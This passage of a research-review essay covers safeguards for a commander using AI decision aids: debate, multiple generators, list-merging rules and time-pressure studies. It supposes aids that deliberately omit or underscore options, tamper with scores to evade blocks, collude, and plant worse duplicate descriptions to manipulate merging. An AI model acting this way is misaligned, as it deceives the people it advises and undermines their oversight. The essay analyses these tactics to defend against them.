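*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a trial in which a language model played devil's advocate in decision-making groups with junior members. The model's effect on decisions was subtle. One junior member felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI.

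In a larger experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose a job candidate in a hidden-profile task, where each member had facts that the others lacked. Some groups got help from a model that summarized the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, but wasn't told who the best candidate was. Of the groups with the model, 56.5% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without it, so its help seems to have changed people's choices.

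The experiment can't show how much of this came from the devil's advocacy, because the model always did all three jobs. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 281 groups had to pick a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The results may differ because the AI facilitator wasn't a devil's advocate, but the two experiments also used different tasks.

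Unlike an officer in the same role, a model has no career to protect and can read a harbor log in seconds if given access. But it is still an assigned dissenter, and people may discount it for that reason. In the hidden-profile tasks, the best option was also on the list from the beginning.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate fails if nobody can find the lie. Suppose the first system argues that ferries can't get everyone out by nightfall, using 100 time estimates, one for each step of loading and sailing. Each estimate is a minute too long. No single estimate looks wrong, but the total is 100 minutes too long. The second system may conclude that ferries are faster than this but be unable to show which estimates are wrong.

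Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) cites a December 2020 post about it. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018, using the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow their dispute to one line, but the judge might not understand the words in it.

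The original theory of debate assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Brown-Cohen and others have since proposed another protocol aimed at obfuscated arguments. These results apply to tasks that someone can write out as a procedure, with steps that a person or instrument can check, but nobody has written out the choice of an evacuation route that way.

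*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes a more practical reply, in which the systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can verify. In the evacuation, they might report that they disagree only about the total time for the ferry. An officer can then call the harbormaster and ask how long the ferry took last week, without looking at any of the 100 estimates.

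### Judges who reward the better speaker

AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' opinions on British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had voted on which positions to argue. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

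Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. These conversations were one-sided and covered questions with no right answer, so they show how far AI can move people but not how often it misleads them.

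Supporters of debate can reply that the two AI debaters are equally skilled, so their persuasive skill should cancel out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when only one side uses rhetorical tricks. Each of 369 judges read an AI debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. The researchers chose both suspects in advance and rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

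The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary slanted writing might have a smaller effect. But the opponent's replies didn't cancel the effect of the manipulation. Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate could tell which side was being manipulative, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap, because there were only four stories and the same side always went first in each. A commander can easily avoid the problem by having both systems write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did, and randomizing which one she reads first.

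Word limits look like the best remedy so far. They removed the AI's advantage over practiced debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment and restrained the critic in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' training runs. They also save reading time. However, a short limit can cut off a good argument that needs explaining, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concede.

Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward the evidence. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But more careful judges may have been more likely both to look at the evidence and to be right, so telling every judge to look at it might help less than this gap suggests. Debaters can also influence judges who reach the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can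 still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

### Two copies of the same system

Debate needs opponents of similar strength, because a much stronger system might tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model for both sides. Rahman and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.5.

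Debaters that are copies of the same model are equally skilled but share the same gaps, as does a red team that relies on the planners' aid. Two copies can argue skillfully about the north road and the airlift without either mentioning boats.

The commander can give different information to two equally skilled copies of a model. One could get the harbor log and no planning templates, while the other gets the usual briefing data. Using a different developer's model may also help, depending on how many gaps it shares with the first. Systems that benefit from the same choice might criticize each other less, which is why Irving and colleagues require that one side's gain be the other's loss.

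### Known answers and open decisions

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers so they can count the judges' mistakes. The results are useful for the parts of a briefing that are either true or false, such as a claim that the pier works. A second system can help the commander reject such a claim if it is false.

Two honest AI systems can agree on every fact and still recommend different routes if they disagree about how much risk to accept for a faster exit. No answer key can settle which of them should have won the debate. A researcher could at most check whether the debate led the commander toward the choice she would make with full information and plenty of time.

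Omission is easier to test than that. A researcher could take planning problems with a known best option, remove that option from the first system's list, and count how often the second system names it and how often the judge then picks it. Suppose the aid leaves out the best option in 20 of 100 briefings. If the second system names it in 10 of those and the commander picks it in 7 of the 10, she makes 7 more good decisions with debate, minus any that debate led her to abandon in the other 80 briefings. The experiments with human judges give some idea of how often a judge picks the best option once it is named, but not of how often the second system would name a missing option, because the right answer was always among the answers the judges saw.

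## Do several AI systems leave out the same options?

In the debate experiments with human judges, someone had already supplied the right answer. If the commander fears that nobody will supply it, she can ask several AI systems to each list options, hoping that one of them mentions the boats. This works badly if several systems leave out the same option for a shared reason, which is called correlated omission.

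### Three lists and one shared gap

Suppose each of three systems leaves out the best option in 20% of briefings. If their omissions are independent, all three leave it out in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of briefings. A commander who consults all three would then miss it 8 times in 1,000, compared with 200 times when using only one.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as old harbor data, makes all three systems leave out the best option in 10% of briefings. Each system leaves it out in 20% of briefings overall, so the other 10 percentage points must come from the remaining 90% of briefings, where each system leaves it out one time in nine (0.1 ÷ 0.9). All three do so in 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 0.14%, of those briefings, which is 0.12% of all briefings. Adding the 10% gives about 10.1%, or 101 briefings in 1,000.

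| Number of systems | All omit it, unrelated gaps | All omit it, shared cause in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When systems miss options because of a shared cause, adding a second system helps a lot, but adding more hardly helps. Reducing the shared cause works better. If it affects 5% of briefings instead of 10%, and each system still misses the best option in 20% of briefings overall, three systems all miss it in about 5.4%.

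Adding a list with different gaps also helps more than adding another good AI system's list. If a staff's list contains the best option only 40% of the time, but its gaps are unrelated to those of the three AI systems, adding it cuts the chance that every list omits the best option from 10.1% to 6.1%. Adding a fourth AI system with the same shared gap would cut that chance only to 10.0%.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

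Software engineers have faced this problem too. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. This method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

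Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed on two of those cases.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common classroom doesn't explain them. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing catches individual slips but leaves the shared ones, in which case several well-tested aids could still have the same faults.

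Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what the experiment involved. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for one small program, and had said the method might still work, though less well than the theory predicted.

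In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

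Using different coding tools, mostly from different companies, only slightly reduced identical failures. Among pairs of programs in which both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and voting is good at overruling one bad member. The worst groups failed 419 times because at least two of their members failed at the same time.

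### How often language models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

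Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. A commander who buys the best system from each of three developers may therefore get less variety than she expects. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

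These percentages don't show how often two models are wrong together. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are wrong on 10, with the same answer on 6 of those, and exactly one is wrong on another 20. Kim and colleagues' measure counts only the questions both models got wrong, so it gives 60% agreement (6 of 10). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the questions at least one model got wrong, which gives 20% (6 of 30). The second measure is more useful to someone choosing a second system, because it is lower when one model is right where the other fails.

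Neither measure covers which options the aids list, though. Two aids could both wrongly recommend the north road but still list the boats, so the commander can choose them. They could also make different errors, one recommending the north road and the other the airlift, but share the more important fault of leaving out the boats.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. Twenty firms used randomly chosen language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would miss every interview list, but about 20% did. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so part of this agreement may be correct. The models were also given every résumé, whereas an aid has to come up with an option like the sea route on its own.

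### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, which required the models to produce their own answers. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

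Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question will look alike even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. They also point out that the original study didn't measure how similar people's answers are. Kim and colleagues, however, quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

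In a new set of 750 answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5%, but they also found 36 other comparisons, many of them rare. These other comparisons are the most useful finding for option lists. Twenty-six of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. In the evacuation, the north road may likewise be the answer every system gives first. If so, the commander should ask each system for a list and read all of it, because the boats may be in eighth place.

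The range may narrow further when people also let AI choose for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had AI agents choose between Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. A generic agent favored popular pages. An agent with information about the user favored them less, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics.

In a second experiment, 348 people and their agents chose films, books and podcasts. The generic agent's choices were more popular than people's own but also more varied. The personalized agent's choices were less popular and, on one of two measures, less varied. So agents don't always make choices less varied, and Matz and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models on matters of taste. Still, favoring popular choices is a problem if the best way out of a town is an unusual one, and several aids personalized to the same commander's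 habits could narrow her options in the same way.

### Making the generators differ

Systems from different developers are the easiest remedy to buy, but the coding and multiple-choice results suggest they are a weak one. In the hiring simulation too, applicants were only slightly more likely to be left off every list when all the firms used one company's models. Rival developers may also omit the same option because none of them profits from it.

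Giving the systems different data, such as the harbor log to only one of them, should help more when they leave out the same options because they share old data. It won't help if they share a habit from training, such as treating evacuations as convoys.

Giving each system different instructions takes almost no effort. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, though more varied answers aren't necessarily better. The instructions also have to differ in more than wording. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different specification language, so they were independent only in syntax. If one officer who believes the only ways out are by road and by air writes all three requests, all three systems may leave out the boats.

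The commander could have a second officer write one of the requests, or she could rule out the obvious answers in the request itself. "You have no vehicles or aircraft. How do you get 400 people out?" leaves a system with little to suggest except boats, walking and a truce. Her staff can write this one-sentence restriction weeks ahead. A self-interested AI system could still answer badly on purpose.

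People and machines probably leave out different options, with some overlap. The students in 1986 and the AI systems in 2026 both had trouble with geometry. A generator that follows fixed rules, like the standing form with a heading for the sea, is crude, but unlike people and language models, it leaves out the same things every time, so anyone can find the gaps by reading the form in advance.

### Taking the list away from the system that chooses

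de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, propose a stricter separation. They work at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander and published the design in February 2026. A simple program outside the AI system's control draws up a deliberately long list of candidates. The AI system scores them and argues for and against each one, but can't add or remove any. A second program then applies fixed rules and a lottery to choose which candidates people see, and a final check requires arguments on both sides and shuffles the order.

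In the evacuation, the aid could no longer leave the sea route off the first list. But it could still give the route a bad score, and the second program drops candidates that score too low. The route would then be left out anyway, unless someone else supplies the scores or the rules protect some low-scoring candidates.

The simulation results support this worry. On 15 financial tasks, two kinds of score tampering biased what people would see without triggering a block in about 83% and 75% of runs. Slanted arguments succeeded in 30% of runs, and attempts to influence the order never succeeded. On an index where 0 means the system favors no candidate, the full design scored 0.81. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz reply that they aimed to stop an AI system from guaranteeing an outcome, not to remove its influence. They didn't simulate an attack by omission because the design prevents the AI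 system from deleting candidates.

They also exclude some threats from the start:

- several AI systems colluding
- someone compromising the outside programs or the source of randomness
- failures of the cryptography
- someone corrupting or manipulating the person who decides

The first and last of these are to be expected from a capable aid. The tests also used a small, fixed pool of candidates and no human decision-makers. A bank can list its possible choices beforehand more easily than a commander can list every way out of an unfamiliar town.

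### Who merges the lists

If three systems each supply ten options, the commander has up to 30 to read. Someone will shorten the pooled list, and whoever does will again control which options she sees.

Voting is a bad way to merge the systems' lists because it can drop an option that only one system lists, and such options may be the reason for using three systems. Suppose the three systems' gaps are unrelated, so that all three omit the best option in only 0.8% of briefings. If the merger keeps only options that at least two systems list, the best option is also lost in the 9.6% of briefings where exactly two systems omit it, which brings the total to 10.4%. The commander then loses nearly all the benefit of unrelated gaps.

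*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how a majority vote can reject a correct answer. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Weaker models in the vote may also have lowered the score.

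The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because with four choices per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Similarly, a large enough pool of options will contain the best one almost by chance, and the hard part is recognizing it.

An AI system that merges the lists may have the same gaps as the systems that wrote them. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, a grader marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same error, and it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A merging system that treats the pier as closed could therefore delete the boats from the one list that includes them.

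A fixed rule is safer. Each system may submit five options, the merger combines only true duplicates, and every remaining option goes to the commander. Merging might reduce fifteen options to eight. If she has time to consider only five, the rule could reserve two places for options that just one system listed and fill them at random. The limit on each list stops a system from hiding the sea route among 50 versions of the convoy option.

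Even then, an officer should check the duplicates. A capable aid that predicts another system will suggest a ferry could list "small boats, two trips, high risk of drowning", so that the merger combines the two and keeps the worse description.

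## Experiments under time pressure

Much of the appeal of a decision aid is that it reduces how much the commander has to read, but most of the defenses so far add to it. A short list can improve decisions as well as save time. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit in a game about fighting a wildfire.

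### What a shorter list can buy

In the experiment, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten games. Players saw a forest divided into 100 tiles, some on fire. Each turn they put out one burning tile, while fire could spread from the others to healthy neighboring tiles. The aim was to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible.

An AI agent rated every burning tile. The system rescaled the ratings so that the highest was 1 and the lowest was 0, then let players choose only tiles rated within a set distance of the highest. At a distance of 0, players essentially had to choose the tile the AI rated highest, and at 1 they could choose any burning tile.

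The researchers scored games by how many tiles caught fire. At the best setting, a distance of about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any tile, which means they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. They did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. Most of the larger gain came from the AI's ratings, since the agent did nearly as well without a human player.

Straitouri and colleagues trained the agent to save tiles, which was also the players' goal. They had 400 games at each setting to find out how much narrowing helped. The commander can't run her evacuation 400 times, and her aid may have been built for a different goal from hers, such as filling trucks.

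Suppose her aid scores the north road at 1, the south road at 0.96, the airlift at 0.92, the sea route at 0.3 and the truce at 0. With a distance of 0.1, she may choose only one of the roads or the airlift. If the sea route were actually her best option and scored 0.3 only because the harbor data were old, the rule that helped the players would remove it.

Players could see what the system had ruled out because forbidden tiles stayed on the screen in a faded color. A decision aid could similarly gray out the sea route instead of deleting it, and still let the commander choose it. The game didn't test such an override. It was also turn-based, so it shows what narrowing the options can do for people facing a complicated choice, but doesn't show the effect under time pressure.

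Still, the people who could choose any tile did worst, so putting every option back on the list can lead to poorer choices when the aid is good and shares the decider's goal.

### Commanders who consider one option

Experienced people in a hurry may not compare options at all. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed fire commanders about unusual incidents that had called for expertise. They examined 156 decision points and found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in less than 12% of them.

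In over 80% of cases, the commander recognized the situation as typical of a kind of fire and knew a typical response. Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, the model's central claim is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one. She can then check whether it will work, and needs a second option only if it won't.

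A commander being interviewed may forget an option she dismissed in half a second, and interviews can't show how often a better option never came to mind. But they cover real emergencies, which few of the experiments on option lists do.

Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed a related model of how people generate options and choose among them. If good options tend to come to mind early, an experienced person can do well by taking the first one, and may do worse by searching further. A later experiment with 54 handball players, *When to blink and when to think*, supports this idea. Players who preferred to decide intuitively made faster and better choices in attacking situations than players who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive, so skill may explain some of the difference.

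This is a problem for any defense that depends on comparing a long list of options. Suppose three AI systems give the commander 15 options between them. Reading them at 40 seconds each would take her whole ten minutes, and comparing every pair would mean 105 comparisons. If she decides as the fire commanders did, she'll stop at the first option that looks workable, so the boats could be eighth on the list and still not affect her decision.

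A fire commander's first idea normally comes from years of fighting fires, but if she opens the aid's briefing before thinking about the problem, it comes from the aid. She may then check that the north road it suggests is passable and give the order. She would be following her usual method, but the aid would have supplied the option that should have come from her experience.

This suggests that rehearsal could help. A commander who has practiced an evacuation by sea may think of boats when she sees a town with a harbor, without having to read about them. None of these studies tested this, and practice on the wrong cases could do harm. For example, if every exercise ends with a convoy, she may learn to think only of convoys.

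### AI advice against the clock

*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring how heavily people rely on AI, describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools as "robust". In its experiment, 40 people built web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. The researchers assumed that the shorter deadline would increase reliance and used this expected effect to check their new measure, so the experiment is not an independent test of the effect. Two of the studies they cite for it have less clear-cut results.

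*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by following a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Some participants saw its advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first.

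In the main experiment, half of the 316 people had on-screen timers that recommended taking no more than 60 seconds per alien. The table shows how long people took and how often they gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
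| Own answer first | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The timer significantly increased reliance on poor advice among people who saw the advice first. Answering first gave some protection, and under the timer it added 14 seconds per alien. But it didn't make people noticeably more accurate. Under the timer, people who answered first scored 76% and people who saw the advice first scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who answered first presumably replaced some of the AI's mistakes with their own.

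An extra 14 seconds per decision matters more when many decisions are waiting. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for someone who answers first. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room might reasonably choose to see the advice first. A commander with ten minutes to plan one evacuation can spare 14 seconds, though working out her own answer first may take longer than solving a puzzle does.

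An earlier experiment by the same team had less clear results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Among those who saw the advice first, the rate of following poor advice rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer, an increase that could be due to chance. People who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. If commanders do the same, a week of urgent decisions could make them careless on the next quiet day.

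Swaroop and colleagues could also predict from people's behavior in the first half of a session who would rely too much on the AI in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised these people's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well when they saw the advice first, and were faster. A staff could therefore use exercises to identify which officers need the slower procedure and require it only of them.

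### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

The countdown made the pathologists rely on the AI slightly more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. But the countdown didn't change how often the AI led them into a serious mistake. The researchers counted a serious mistake when a pathologist started on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown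 and 19 of 280 without it.

These mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging about 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19 without it. Each group had only 19 cases, so the result is more a reason to run a bigger study than reliable evidence.

Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error fell from 15.3 percentage points without the AI to 12.2 with it, although some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images twice. But when they followed the AI and moved their estimates across the threshold, they corrected 29 mistakes and made 38 new ones.

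More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a commander shouldn't take her confidence in a briefing as a sign that she has checked it. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work usually feel pressure from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown, and may behave differently.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest experiment to military command. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually got advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who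 did the same task in 2022.

On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The public had averaged 52% in practice rounds with two possible answers, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets had averaged 77%. The gap remained when the model adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also differed in their training, their knowledge of AI and the year they took part, so the experiment can't show which of these protected them.

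The cadets were less discerning about labels, switching answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had randomized whether the advice was right regardless of the label, so responding to the label couldn't help the cadets. In real life it would help if the label were true, but a self-interested supplier can describe any system as extensively tested.

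All the cadets had a deadline, so the experiment can't show how much harm the deadline did. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't test whether people miss something the system never mentions. The alien and tissue-slide experiments couldn't test this either, because people could give the right answer even if the AI hadn't suggested it.

### Do people in a hurry use the checks?

In two of these experiments, people had what they needed to catch bad advice. The alien puzzles displayed every rule, and the AI supported its recommendation with a symptom people could verify. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and could see all of those features in the easier images. The cadets usually resisted wrong advice, but people solving puzzles under the timer accepted poor advice more than half the time if they saw it first. Evidently, people in a hurry may not check advice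 even when the means to do so are on the screen.

None of these experiments measured how often people used an optional check, such as a button that opens the rejected options, with and without a deadline. Such an experiment would be useful. The travel agents seldom rearranged their biased flight displays, which suggests that people would seldom use the check.

A deadline can also make people ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. When they had less time to revise their answers, they usually relied on the AI less. Together with the findings on fire commanders and alien puzzles, this suggests that time pressure often makes people more likely to stick with whichever idea came first, their own or the machine's. However, people who answered first in the alien puzzles followed poor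 advice slightly more under the timer.

Having her own first idea would then help the commander resist the north road, but it could also make her dismiss the boats when someone mentions them. She avoids some of that risk if she asks about the harbor before settling on a route.

### When each defense takes time

The table sorts the defenses by how much of the commander's ten minutes they use and gives the evidence for each placement. Her staff can do some of the work before the crisis, and a computer can do some in seconds. The rest has to happen while she is deciding.

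| Defense | When its cost falls | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and standing forms | before the crisis | inference |
| Preplanned, rehearsed options | before the crisis | inference, partly from the fire commanders |
| Shuffled order | machine speed | inference, but a safe one |
| Extra generators | machine speed to write, her minutes to read | Air Force experiment for writing, inference for reading |
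| Own answer first | her minutes | experiment with a timer: 14 seconds per puzzle |
| Rejected options | her minutes | inference |
| Red team or devil's advocate | before the crisis to prepare, her minutes to hear | inference, plus experiments without a deadline |
| Written techniques | her staff's minutes, then hers | inference |
| AI debate | her minutes | experiment without a deadline: about 11 minutes per session |

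Only the row for answering first comes from an experiment that compared people with and without a deadline. The debate figure was measured in people with no reason to rush, and a single paragraph of criticism would take much less time. The experiments on devil's advocates don't show how long a commander needs to hear one objection.

Of the safeguards, adding systems that generate more options can most easily leave the extra work to the decision-maker. As the Air Force experiment showed, writing the options takes almost none of her time, but reading them could take all of it. If a second system may add only one option to the decision aid's list, the machines still do most of the extra work, although whoever chooses which option to add gains some control over the list.

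Work done in advance can go out of date. A plan to leave by sea is useless if the pier has collapsed, and criteria written for a routine evacuation may not cover the 30 people who can't walk. Someone has to keep the plans current, and the commander may still need a minute to adjust the weights. The aid should also be tested before the crisis, which is the approach the FDA takes to software for urgent medical decisions.

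A staff can also work in parallel. Suppose the commander spends 20 seconds naming her own first option, two minutes reading the aid's three options, one minute reading the ones it rejected, two minutes hearing and answering an objection, and three minutes on a call to the harbor. The total is 8 minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves little time to give orders. If an officer calls the harbor while she reads, she needs only 5 minutes and 20 seconds. These times are guesses, but the saving doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A physician alone with a patient has nobody to share the work with, so she has more to gain from preparation and from checks that a computer can do in seconds.
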